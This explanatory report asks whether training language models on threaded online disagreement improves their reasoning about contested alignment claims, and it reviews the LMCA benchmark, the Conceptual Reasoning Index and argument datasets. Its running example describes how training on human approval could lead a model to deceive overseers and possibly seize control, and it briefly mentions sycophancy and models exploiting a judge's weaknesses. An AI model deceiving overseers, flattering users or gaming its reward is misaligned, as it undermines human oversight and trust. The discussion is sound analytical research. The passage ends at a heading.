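# Does training on threaded disagreement improve model reasoning about contested alignment claims?

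## What is threaded disagreement, and why might a model learn from it?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Much of its theory is argued in prose. A researcher publishes an essay on what future systems will do and why, readers object below it, and the researcher or a bystander answers them. Threaded disagreement is this kind of exchange, in which each objection or answer is a separate message attached to the one it responds to. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from both essays and threads. The question is whether a model trained on threaded disagreement reasons better about unsettled alignment claims than a model trained on essays alone.

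### Essays, threads and debates

A standalone essay presents one author's case without replies from anyone else. A thread is a set of messages in which each message after the first replies to an earlier one. Several people can reply to the same message, so a thread forms a tree. A rebuttal chain is one path through that tree, from a claim through an objection to the replies that follow. In a structured debate, the organisers assign the sides and fix the turns, and a judge usually decides who won. The literature uses these terms more loosely. The survey *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era* (2025) reports little or no consensus on what "discussion" and "dialogue" mean, and notes that threads can contain elements of every other style of discussion.

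An important difference between threads and debates is what the participants are trying to do. *Socratrees* (2018), a study of argument software for lay users, borrows a distinction from argumentation theory between persuasion dialogue, in which each party tries to convince the other, and deliberation dialogue, in which the parties look for the best course of action. Debaters are trying to persuade, while people in a thread may be doing either, often without saying which, and nobody has the job of declaring a result.

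Essays and threads also differ in structure. *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (2016) distinguishes monological models, which describe how the parts of a single argument fit together, from dialogical models, which describe how arguments in an exchange relate to one another. Essays have plenty of internal structure, and threads add relations between arguments. Essays can contain some of these relations too, because good essayists raise and answer objections to their own case (procatalepsis). Even-handed writing is rarer. In *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse* (2016), only 4% of the annotated web documents were neutral overall and gave arguments for both sides. That figure excludes partisan texts that contain a rebuttal or two.

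### What makes an alignment claim contested

A contested claim is one that informed people disagree about and that no accepted test has yet settled. This is close to what *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) calls a conceptual question, where people have no realistic access to the true answer and no widely accepted method for finding it, but can still make progress by weighing arguments. Whether humans have free will is a conceptual question, but whether a given chemical causes cancer is not, because there are accepted methods for finding the answer, even if they take a long time. Many important subjects involve both kinds of question.

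The example from here on is the claim that training on human approval will lead a capable model to deceive its overseers. Ajeya Cotra made an extended case for it in a 2022 essay, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. She argued, roughly, that developers train a powerful model on many tasks and reward it according to how people rate its work. Those people make systematic errors, so in some situations a deceitful answer earns a higher rating than an honest one. If the model understands its training well enough to recognize those situations, the training pushes it to deceive people in them. Cotra also argued that such a model could seize control. Her whole argument assumes that companies race ahead, that the method keeps working at larger scale, and that companies take only basic safety measures.

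She also described why the matter might stay unsettled. Researchers already had many examples of models finding unintended ways to earn reward, but the two camps drew different conclusions from them. People who worried about a takeover cited the examples as warning signs, while people who did not worry could point out that the behaviour was mostly harmless and easy to correct.

### One claim, written twice

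Here is an invented essay on the claim, cut to a paragraph.

> Training a capable model on human approval will lead it to deceive its overseers, because people sometimes prefer a pleasing falsehood to an unwelcome truth, and the model will learn when they do. Overseers make systematic errors, and each one rewards the model for departing from honesty. This undercuts the hope some people have that honesty will win out because it is simpler to learn. There is also a proof that this kind of training can favour deception. Later checks will not remove the problem, because they help only where someone can establish what really happened. On work that nobody can check, they just teach the model to hide its deception better.

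The same content as a thread has six messages.

| Message | Replies to | Content | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Training a capable model on human approval will lead it to deceive its overseers, because people sometimes prefer pleasing falsehoods. | Opening claim |
| 2 | 1 | Honesty is simpler to learn. One rule, "report what is true", covers nearly every case, while deceit also takes a working picture of what each overseer will believe. | Attacks 1 |
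| 3 | 2 | Overseers err in regular ways, and each regular error rewards a departure from the simple rule. | Attacks 2 |
| 4 | 3 | There is a proof that this kind of training can favour deception when overseers see only part of what happened. | Supports 3 |
| 5 | 1 | Overseers can go back later, check a sample of the work with better tools and penalise any deceit they find. | Attacks 1 |
| 6 | 5 | Granted where someone can establish what happened; "will" is too strong there. On work that nobody can check, the claim stands. | Concedes part of 5 |

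The proof in the fourth message is real and comes from *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a paper co-written by Stuart Russell, Anca Dragan and others. In a post introducing the paper, one co-author remarked that much of the earlier forum discussion of deceptive AI had been philosophical, and that the paper proves deception is one of two ways training on human feedback fails when developers use it improperly. The proof moves part of the dispute into mathematics but doesn't settle it, because deception that can arise under stated conditions may still not arise in practice.

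The essay and the thread make nearly the same points, but a reader gets different things from them. The essayist chose the objections, decided how strongly to put them and had the last word. The essayist presents the objection about later checks together with its answer, so the reader never sees the claim being narrowed. The reader can see that happen in the thread, where the "will" in the first message is out of date by the sixth, although nobody has gone back to edit it. But the essayist also draws the points together into a verdict, which no message in the thread does. Nor does anyone in the thread say whether the person who called honesty simpler was persuaded by the reply or just stopped replying.

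Real forums are messier. *Decision Making with Argumentation Graphs* (2019) describes how arguments get harder to follow as more people join. It also describes how people return to a much earlier post by addressing its writer by name, which creates a side-thread that a linear forum cannot record. A single post may also contain several thoughts and be as long as an article.

### How a model learns from text

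Developers begin by splitting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, next-token training lowers the quantity

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

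which is large when the model found the actual text surprising. Nothing in this formula separates a good reply from a bad one. A careful rebuttal and a cheap jibe count the same, token for token.

A thread might still teach a model something that an essay does not. To predict the reply to the objection "honesty is simpler to learn", it helps to have learned which weakness in it an able opponent would attack. An essayist's answer to an objection is easier to predict, because the essayist chose the objection already knowing how to answer it. The thread's advantage depends on the model being able to tell which message replies to which. Serialisation, which turns a tree of messages into a single sequence of text, can preserve or lose that information.

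Supervised fine-tuning is further training of the same kind on a smaller set of example texts that developers have chosen for the model to reproduce, so its quality depends on their choices. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own outputs, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For an arithmetic problem, the scorer can compare the final answer with the right one. A contested claim has no established right answer, so the score has to come from the judgment of a person or another model. A developer who rewards a model for arguments that people find convincing has therefore recreated the situation in the running example on a small scale.

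### Three abilities under one name

"Better reasoning" about a contested claim could mean that a model is better at judging an objection: whether it is correct, whether it addresses something the claim depends on, and how much it weakens the claim. Cooper and colleagues argue that this is easier than judging the conclusion. They observe that few large philosophical debates have ended in agreement, yet people on both sides often acknowledge the same arguments as important. Someone undecided about deceptive AI can still say that the objection from simplicity deserves an answer and that a complaint about Cotra's choice of names for her imaginary company does not.

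Another ability is keeping track of which objections have been answered. Cooper and colleagues give the case of Alice, who proposes utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most good overall, and Bob, who objects that the theory struggles with infinite amounts of good. Bob's objection is sensible, but it is nearly irrelevant if Alice has already limited her proposal to finite cases. In the running example, a newcomer might propose later checks as though nobody had thought of them. The point is still sound, but it no longer changes the argument because the claim's author has already partly conceded it.

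The remaining ability is holding a suitable level of confidence. A reader who has followed all six messages should probably believe the narrower form of the claim, but not with certainty. The usual measure of this ability is calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the statements turn out true. Calibration is hard to measure when nobody yet knows which statements are true, and the other abilities are also hard to score without an answer key. A model can also have some of these abilities without the others. For example, it could rate every message in the thread sensibly and remember the concession, but still give 95% confidence in the original claim.

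### Reasons to expect a benefit

The most ambitious argument for learning from disagreement comes from psychology. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed that human reasoning evolved mainly to persuade others and to evaluate their arguments. If so, people should reason badly alone and well in an argument, and on some tasks they do much better in groups. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards and choose which ones to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". About 10% of people working alone get it right, but in group experiments the figure reached 80%. Transcripts show that most participants changed their minds only after thorough persuasion, and in many studies a group found the right answer when no member had it at the start, so deference to the cleverest member does not seem to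 explain the gain.

Mercier and Sperber review experiments in which people who had to defend a view to an experimenter who never pushed back gave shallow arguments and mostly failed to anticipate counterarguments. When mock jurors who had reached a verdict encountered a different one, nearly all of them found arguments against it. If people writing alone behave like the first group, essays in the training data will contain few serious objections, and threads will contain more because opponents supply them. Other experiments found that people can track different speakers' commitments through an argument, and that people who had debated a topic argued better about it afterwards.

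Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, extend the theory to language models, proposing that models trained to reason do well partly because their written reasoning imitates an exchange between different perspectives. But the human evidence is weak where claims are contested. The large gains from group work come from tasks with a demonstrably correct answer, where one person who sees the solution can show it to the rest. People in a thread on deceptive AI can't demonstrate the answer this way, and the results of group work on other kinds of task are very mixed.

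The people in those groups also took part in the argument, whereas a model in training reads a record of one. Research on refutation texts is closer to the model's situation because its participants only read. In a refutation text, the writer states a common error, says that it is wrong and explains what is right. Schroeder and Kucera (2022), in *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning*, give an example: many people think the peregrine falcon is on the US list of endangered and threatened species; it is not; the last subspecies came off the list in 1999. They found that readers of such texts learned more than people in other learning conditions, by 0.41 standard deviations across 44 comparisons with 3,869 people.

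Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024), in *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*, pooled 76 studies and found that refutation texts led to more accurate beliefs than ordinary texts. The effect size was 0.37, which puts the average reader of a refutation text above roughly 64% of the readers of an ordinary text. Perhaps most usefully for the present question, the advantage held even against texts that presented two sides without refuting either, which suggests that an explicit rebuttal adds something to a mere mention of the other view. Danielson and colleagues favour the explanation that the error and the correction are active in the reader's memory at the same time, so they compete and the correction can win. A rebuttal chain also puts a claim next to its rebuttal, but whether anything comparable then happens inside a language model is a separate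 question.

Effects vary widely around this average. The same team estimates that the effect in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.53 to 1.26, and *Examining the impact of text style and epistemic beliefs on conceptual change* notes a smaller number of studies that found no difference between refutation texts and ordinary ones. In *Knowledge transfer in the context of refutation texts*, readers applied what they had learned to new texts they read soon afterwards, but not after a longer gap. The meta-analysis also left out studies with back-and-forth discussion, the nearest human counterpart to a thread.

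A larger difference is that the writer of a refutation text knows the answer. Danielson and colleagues included controversial topics, such as evolution and climate change, and found that the effect was not reliably smaller for them. But those topics are controversial among the public, and the writers of the texts had the scientific answer available. In the running example, each side thinks it is refuting the other.

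### Reasons for doubt

A model trained to predict threads learns to predict everything people do in them. Mercier and Sperber write that skilled arguers look for support for their own views rather than for the truth, and *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse* finds that appeals to emotion, sarcasm and jokes are common in arguments on the web. If people usually respond to "honesty is simpler to learn" with a sneer, next-token training makes the model more likely to sneer too. Selecting threads carefully would help, but it would also make it harder to tell whether the reply structure or the selection caused any improvement.

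Threads can also teach conformity. Mercier and Sperber describe how, when everyone in a group already agrees, members add arguments for the shared view, nobody refutes them, and the group comes to hold that view more strongly. A forum whose regulars mostly share one opinion on AI risk could produce many such threads. Kim and colleagues cite earlier findings that reasoning can fail when a model goes along with a misleading first claim in a pleasant conversation. The partial concession in the running example is valuable because the objection before it justified it. A model could learn the wording of concessions without learning what justifies one. The result would be sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user because of what the user wants or says, without a good reason.

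Threaded disagreement also repeats claims. *Socratrees* lists redundant discussion among the core problems of arguing online at scale, and people who attack a claim usually restate it first. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences* reports substantial evidence against psychologists' earlier worry that repeating a falsehood to correct it would spread it, even among people who had never seen it before. This finding about human readers may not carry over to a model, because next-token training raises the probability of a claim's wording, such as "training on human approval will lead a capable model to deceive its overseers", each time it occurs, even when the next message refutes it.

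## How can reasoning about an unsettled claim be scored?

Finding out whether threads teach a model more than essays do requires scoring a model trained on each, but a contested claim has no agreed answer to score against. Cooper and colleagues instead score how well a model judges arguments, which doesn't require deciding whether the claim is true. Each item in their dataset pairs a position, which can be a bare statement or a whole essay, with a critique of it. People who work on conceptual questions rate the critique, and a model scores higher the closer its own ratings are to theirs.

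The method depends on people agreeing on how strong an argument is even when they disagree about its conclusion. To test this, four to six people independently rated each of 52 critiques, then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their differences. By the end, nearly all the large disagreements had shrunk to 0.3 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. In one case, the raters held opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was correct but still largely agreed on how strong the critique was.

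Cooper and colleagues also assume that judging arguments well helps people reach better conclusions. They support this only by noting that people usually reach philosophical conclusions by weighing arguments. So a model could get better at rating critiques of the claim that training on human approval leads to deception without getting better at telling whether the claim is true.

### Seven ratings for one critique

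One of the paper's examples concerns the is-ought gap, the thesis that purely descriptive premises cannot establish a moral conclusion. The position is that a short argument bridges the gap. Its first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and its second is that everything she believes is true. It follows that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Both premises look purely descriptive.

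One critic answers that premise 1 already contains an "ought". The word does appear there, but premise 1 only reports what Dahlia believes, so someone who thinks nobody has any moral obligations could accept it. Another critic finds the real fault in premise 2. For the argument to work, "everything she believes is true" has to mean, among other things, that people ought to do whatever Dahlia thinks they ought to do, which is a moral claim.

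The table gives seven ratings of each critique by Emery Cooper, who has rated nearly the whole dataset. Two other raters gave almost the same numbers. The last column shows how Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, rated the mistaken critique.

| Rating (0 to 1) | What the rater judges | Critique of premise 1 | Critique of premise 2 | Opus 4 on the critique of premise 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
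| Centrality | How much the position would lose if the claims under attack were false | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.9 |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down what it means | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the argument | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
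| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.9 |

Opus 4 identified premise 1 as grammatically a description but still treated the "ought" inside Dahlia's belief as a moral premise. This was one of its largest errors on the dataset. Cooper and colleagues call it fairly typical, in that the model reached a wrong verdict after little reasoning. When they put worked examples in the prompt, models reasoned more thoroughly and avoided some of these failures.

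Centrality is the share of belief in a position that a complete refutation of the claims under attack would remove, for a reader who fully believed the position before reading the critique. Strength is the share of that reader's belief in those claims that the critique actually removes. The product of the two is the share of belief in the position that the critique removes, so if both are 0.5, the critique removes 0.25. Suppose a position rests on two independent reasons, each with a 50% chance of holding, and either is enough to support it. The position is then 75% likely. Refuting one reason lowers this to 50%, a loss of one third, so an attack on that reason alone has a centrality of about one third.

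These ratings depend closely on what the position claims. In one example from the rubric, the position is that AI agents able to remember everything are potentially very dangerous, and the critic describes a harmless agent that remembers a great deal. The critique gets a fairly high strength but a very low centrality, because it refutes the claim that such agents are necessarily dangerous, which the position doesn't make. Similarly, in the running example, showing that overseers can catch some deceit is central if the claim is that training on human approval *will* lead to deception, but nearly irrelevant if the claim is only that it could.

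Raters give appeals to authority, such as "most philosophers reject this view", a strength of zero. Adding a bad argument to a good critique lowers the critique's correctness score but normally doesn't change its strength score, because the good argument still holds. Raters also give little credit for a point that is "priced in", meaning anyone who held the position would obviously know it already. For example, if someone recommends a policy for its advantages, replying only that it could have downsides gets a strength of zero.

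### Turning ratings into a score

Cooper and colleagues used two scoring rules in 2025. The weighted pairwise ranking error takes two critiques of the same position and checks whether the model puts them in the same order as the human rater. Let rᵢ and rⱼ be the human's overall ratings, with rᵢ the higher. The model's loss on the pair is

- 0 if it also rates critique i higher,
- rᵢ − rⱼ if it rates critique j higher,
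- (rᵢ − rⱼ)/2 if it rates them equally.

The losses are then averaged over all pairs for a position, and over all positions. Mistakes about nearly equal critiques therefore add little to the average loss, which makes sense because their human order may be accidental.

In an invented example, a human and a model rate three critiques of the claim about human approval. The human gives 0.6 to the objection that overseers can check work later, 0.4 to the objection that honesty is simpler to learn, and 0 to a complaint about the names in Cotra's essay. The model gives them 0.5, 0.7 and 0.1. It puts the first two in the wrong order, which adds a penalty of 0.2, and gets the other two pairs right. Its error is 0.2 ÷ 3, or about 0.07. A model that gave all three critiques the same rating would have an error of (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2) ÷ 3 = 0.2. On the real dataset in 2025, random ratings had an error of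 0.173, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, had an error of 0.080.

Because only the order counts, this rule can miss a serious misjudgement. Had Opus 4 given 0.95 to the good critique of the is-ought argument, its 0.9 for the bad one would have cost it nothing. The other rule, a weighted loss, compares the ratings themselves. With Δ for the difference between the human and the model,

loss = 0.5 |Δ overall| + 0.2 |Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1 |Δ clarity| + 0.1 |Δ correctness| + 0.05 |Δ dead weight| + 0.05 |Δ single issue|.

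If the human rates a critique's clarity below 0.5, only the overall and clarity ratings count, each with a weight of 0.5, because ratings of an unintelligible critique mean little. Opus 4's loss on the critique of premise 1 is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.73, about three times its average of 0.242 across the dataset.

The formula multiplies centrality by strength because raters often cannot separate them. Suppose a critic of the running example shows that overseers would catch deceit on checkable work. One rater may see a partly successful attack on the whole claim, and give it high centrality and low strength. Another may see a fully successful attack on one part of the claim, and give it low centrality and high strength. Multiplying the two ratings should give about the same score in both cases.

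Comparing raw ratings also has drawbacks. A model that rates every critique too high scores badly even if it ranks them perfectly, and a weak model can score well by keeping its ratings close to the average. When Cooper and colleagues tried squared error on the overall rating, only a few leading models did better than giving every critique the dataset's average rating, a little over 0.3.

### LMCA and the Conceptual Reasoning Index

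The dataset is now called LMCA, for Language Model Conceptual Argumentation. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings, up from 442 positions and 951 critiques in September 2025. Earlier crowd-rated collections mostly hold arguments of one or two sentences with a single quality score. LMCA covers decision theory, philosophy and risks from advanced AI, among other subjects, so it comes closer to alignment claims than most tests do. But only a small minority of the early items concerned AI safety or decision theory, and a model's total score mainly reflects its performance on other topics.

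According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the LMCA score is now the Pearson correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. A score of 100 means that the two sets of ratings rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. A model no longer loses points for rating every critique 0.2 too high. Because the correlation is calculated across the whole dataset, rating a worthless critique 0.9 lowers the score even if the model gives a better critique of the same position 0.95. The experts' ratings contain some noise, so the team estimates that even an ideal judge would score only about 85.

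LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, and two other tests make up 20% each. The team built the index at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in collaboration with Anthropic.

ACCoRD measures whether a model's probabilities and preferences on conceptual questions are consistent with each other. For example, if one copy of a model gives a 40% chance that training on human approval leads to deception, and another gives a 50% chance that it leads to deception *and* the model then seizes control, at least one answer must be wrong, because two things together are never more likely than one of them alone. Models wrote all of the nearly 14,000 constraints in the full set, which cover 18 types and were filtered automatically. The index uses only the 567 that team members also checked and approved. Inconsistency on a subject is a good reason to distrust a model's reasoning there,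 but consistency is weak evidence that the reasoning is good. A model could assign 95% to every claim about deceptive AI, or 5% to every claim, and violate few constraints. Checking whether its probabilities are accurate would require calibration measures, which depend on known outcomes.

DTBench covers decision theory problems in which an agent's choice is evidence about what a predictor or a copy of the agent has done. In the standard case, Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box containing a small sum. A very reliable predictor has put a large sum in the closed box only if it foresaw that you would take that box alone. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, since people who do so usually end up rich. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, since your choice cannot change what is already inside. The 407 questions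 that count towards the index have correct answers. Another 130, about which choices a model favours, do not count. Epoch AI puts random guessing at 40% on the scored questions and the ceiling at or close to 100%.

The index rescales its parts so that guessing scores 0. Given the weights, the index's ceiling is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the top score on 10 August 2026, at 73.6 ± 2.1. Claude Fable 5 scored lower, although it does better than Anthropic's other models on many outside benchmarks. Index scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the team loosely estimated that LMCA would begin to reach its ceiling around August 2027.

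DTBench is already close to that point, since Fable 5 answers 98% of its questions correctly. The index total is therefore a poor guide to the effects of training on threads, and the LMCA part is the relevant one. A model could raise the total by becoming more consistent or by learning decision theory, without changing how it judges objections.

### Does longer thinking help?

Developers train many recent models to write long chains of reasoning before answering. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models that differed in whether they did this "thinking". Their results are weighted pairwise ranking errors, so lower is better.

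| Model | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.139 | 0.138 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.142 | 0.149 |
| Mistral Medium (thinking version: Magistral) | 0.145 | 0.141 |
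| Mistral Small (thinking version: Magistral) | 0.165 | 0.150 |

Six pairs improved with thinking, three got worse and one stayed the same, but every change was smaller than the margins of error, which were around 0.02. The team's best guess was that developers train thinking mainly on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, and that the skill does not carry over to conceptual questions. The result fits poorly with Kim and colleagues' proposal that reasoning models do well because their reasoning imitates an exchange between perspectives. If it does, the imitation helped little in judging philosophical critiques.

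*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a newer post from the project behind LMCA, reports that two models had lower error when they reasoned before giving a rating than when they gave only a rating. Claude Opus 4.8's error fell 23%, from 0.0651 to 0.0501. The error of Qwen 3.6-27B, a much smaller model from Alibaba, fell 8%, from 0.1082 to 0.0997.

These figures do not overturn the earlier result, because the two tests compared different amounts of reasoning. The 2025 prompt told every model to think step by step, so even the models without "thinking" wrote out some reasoning, and the test compared a little reasoning with a lot. The newer test compared some reasoning with none. Written reasoning evidently helps a strong 2026 model judge a critique, but nobody has repeated the 2025 comparison on models of that strength. The index can't show whether a lot of reasoning helps them more than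 a little, because the team runs every model at its maximum effort.

### Whose judgement does the score measure?

Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques, and most have no other rater. Her judgement is fairly typical of the group's. On 209 critiques that Caspar Oesterheld also rated, his average weighted loss against her first ratings was 0.139, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5. But first ratings are rough. On the critiques that were discussed at length, Cooper's first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.123, and rechecking her work before the discussion reduced the difference to 0.077.

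The discussions brought the raters' scores closer together, which could mean that the raters corrected mistakes or that they conformed. Cooper and colleagues told raters to change a rating only in response to a reason, never because others disagreed, and kept the original ratings so that anyone with access can see what changed. Three large disagreements remained. One was over a critique of the position that every residential district should be forced to match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critic replied that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Overall ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because the raters disagreed about how far someone who proposes forced relocation has already taken that objection into account.

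The raters are a small group of researchers with a shared interest in decision theory and AI risk, and one of the positions is a post from Oesterheld's own blog. A model trained on threads from forums where such people write might move closer to their ratings only because it had learned what they find convincing. Raters from outside the group would help to show whether its reasoning had improved.

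The training text may also overlap with the test. In the 2025 version, 108 positions came from magazines, blogs or online forums. The dataset is not public, but a collection of forum threads could easily include some of the original posts and the objections beneath them. Anyone running the experiment would have to remove these before training.

### Does style give the answer away?

Cooper and colleagues warn that good and bad critiques in the dataset look different. Critiques written by models are disproportionately weak, and the long ones the team wrote are almost always strong, so a model could score well by recognising the author.

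*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports a test of untrained Qwen on one held-out set of critiques that experts had rated 0.1 or lower. Qwen gave scores of at least 0.9 to 29% of the 58 critiques written by models and 10% of the 42 written by people. So it did not automatically give model-written critiques low scores, and their fluency may even have raised its scores. Selection could also explain the difference, because the team had used AI judges to pick some of the model-written critiques, including ones that the judges had overrated.

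The post's main experiment fine-tuned Qwen on the expert ratings. The model answered with a single digit from 0 to 9, and training shifted probability towards the digits nearest the expert rating. After training on about 340 critiques, it no longer scored any of the worthless ones 0.9 or higher. Across five train/test splits, it closed about half the gap between untrained Qwen and Opus.

The gain survived when the critiques were reworded, which suggests that the trained model had not merely memorised turns of phrase. The results were less clear when the critiques were translated into Mandarin, where the trained model did worse than the untrained one in two of the five divisions. Stopping training too early may explain part of this. In a longer run on one division, the error fell from 0.1106 to 0.0532 in English and from 0.0980 to 0.0547 in Mandarin. The post still allows for superficial cues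 that survive rewording, which could include length and level of detail.

These results also set a baseline for any experiment with threads. A few hundred expert ratings of single critiques, without replies, made a mid-sized model a much better judge. If a model trained on thousands of threads improves by less than that, the threads are an inefficient way to teach the skill.

### What the score leaves out

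The index measures only how well a model judges critiques, although a model trained to predict the next message in a thread gets its most direct practice in writing them. Cooper and colleagues hope to add a measure of how well models write critiques. One model would write a new critique of an LMCA position, and another would rate it after seeing the rubric and the existing critiques with their expert ratings. They report that this method gives fairly accurate ratings. Using those ratings to train models would be riskier. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* predicts that models rewarded by such a judge would exploit its weaknesses rather than reason better.

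LMCA also covers only one step of an argument, a position followed by a critique. In the running example, a model could rate the objection from simplicity, or the objection from later checks, as a critique of the opening claim. LMCA would not test whether the model can assess if the reply about overseers' regular errors answers the objection from simplicity. It also would not test whether the model can detect that the claim's author has conceded part of the point about later checks, unless someone wrote up the narrower claim as a new position. If threads have a distinctive advantage over essays, it is probably that they teach a model to follow an argument over several replies, and a model could learn this without any change in its LMCA score.

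### What happens to LMCA scores after unrelated training

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used LMCA to look for side effects of training models to prefer a modest, safe gain to a gamble on a huge one. Their theory was that a misaligned AI with this preference might accept payment for cooperating instead of risking a rebellion. They wrote twelve descriptions of a risk-averse character and put each one in the prompt of a frozen copy of the model. They then trained the model to answer as that copy did, but with no description in its own prompt.

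For the LMCA test, each model rated 747 critiques of 287 positions, and the team applied the weighted loss from 2025. The team had to write its own rating prompt, so its figures can be compared with one another but not with those of Cooper and colleagues. The full results cover two sizes of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. They omit the Qwen models because most of the larger one's answers hit the length limit before giving a rating.

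| Version of the model | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training (95% interval) | 0.355 (0.339–0.372) | 0.318 (0.301–0.335) |
| Twelve risk-averse versions, lowest to highest | 0.341–0.357 | 0.310–0.324 |
| Version with an unrelated character | 0.378 | 0.347 |

All twelve risk-averse versions stayed within the untrained model's interval at both sizes. Most had a slightly lower loss than the untrained model, but all the comparisons share that one baseline. If its loss was slightly high by chance, every trained version would look better. Training changed the models' attitudes to risk without measurably changing how well they judged arguments.

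The unrelated character, who keeps a small mineral museum and cares about honest labels and friendly service, was a control. The versions trained on this character's description became worse at judging philosophical critiques, by 0.023 and 0.029, although nothing in the description concerns argument. The evidence is not overwhelming, because the intervals before and after training overlap a little and each figure comes from a single training run. But a shift of this size from an unrelated description makes a similar shift after training on threads hard to interpret. Comparing threads with essays would require several training runs for each kind of text, plus another model trained on the same amount of text with no arguments in it.

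## Which collections of arguments and rebuttals exist?

Researchers have published millions of arguments as data, mostly for argument mining, which means automatically finding claims, premises and the relations between them. Anyone training a model on threaded disagreement needs to know which of four things a collection records: which message answers which, whether the answer attacks or supports, how good people thought the argument was, and whether anybody changed their mind. None of the collections below records all four.

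Most of the real exchanges come from Kialo and the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. On Kialo, a user posts a thesis, others add short claims for or against it, and each later claim replies to exactly one earlier one. *GraphNLI* (Agarwal, Joglekar and colleagues, 2022) uses a snapshot of the site from January 2020. On ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to talk them out of it. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) uses its threads from January 2013 to August 2015. Two newer sets cover later years. *ArgCMV* (Gurjar, Goyal and Chandrasekharan, 2025) includes only exchanges between two people, while *SAD* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides whole threads into dialogues.

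Other collections come from settings with fixed roles. *OpenDebateEvidence* (Roush, Shabazz and colleagues, 2024) gathers the evidence that American school and college debaters use in competitions. *DISPUTool 3.0* (Goffredo, Dore and colleagues, 2025) describes a labelled corpus of televised US presidential debates. *I'd Like to Have an Argument, Please* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2024) uses reviews of scientific papers paired with rebuttals by the papers' authors. IBM's Rank-30k contains short arguments that crowd workers wrote on set topics and other people rated, but no exchanges.

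Two collections hold writing about alignment. Volunteers at StampyAI, a group that answers questions about AI safety, maintain the *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, which gathers papers, blogs and selected forum posts. The other is a May 2026 crawl of LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, and includes the comments.

| Collection | Unit | Size | Reply links | Other labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
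| Kialo snapshot | Discussion tree | 1,560 | Yes | Attack or support on every reply; votes on impact |
| ChangeMyView, 2013–2015 | Discussion tree | 20,626 (1,260,266 messages) | Yes | Replies that changed the poster's mind |
| ArgCMV | Argument | 12,262 | Yes, between two people | Side; key points |
| SAD | Dialogue | 392,822 | Yes | Stance; five argument strategies |
| OpenDebateEvidence | Piece of evidence | 4,830,561 (3,512,280 with full text) | No | Side; speech; type of argument; debater's summary |
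| US presidential debates | Claim or premise | 55,679, from 44 debates | Between claims and premises | Attack or support; fallacies |
| Peer reviews | Review with rebuttal | 4,764 | Between single points | None |
| IBM Rank-30k | Short argument | About 30,000 | No | Quality ratings |
| Alignment Research Dataset | Document | 14,271 | No | Votes; number of comments; topic tags |
| LessWrong crawl | Post with comments | 45,933 (906,338 comments) | Yes | Net score; retractions |

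The largest row counts are misleading, partly because debaters reuse one another's evidence. When Roush and colleagues removed near-duplicates from OpenDebateEvidence, only 756,178 of its millions of rows remained. The full dataset also covers only 68 debate topics, whereas SAD covers 20,619. The range of topics may matter more than the number of arguments. *Large Language Models in Argument Mining* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) reports a finding that diverse training data often helped more than a larger quantity when the task was to find arguments on a given topic.

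### Who answers whom

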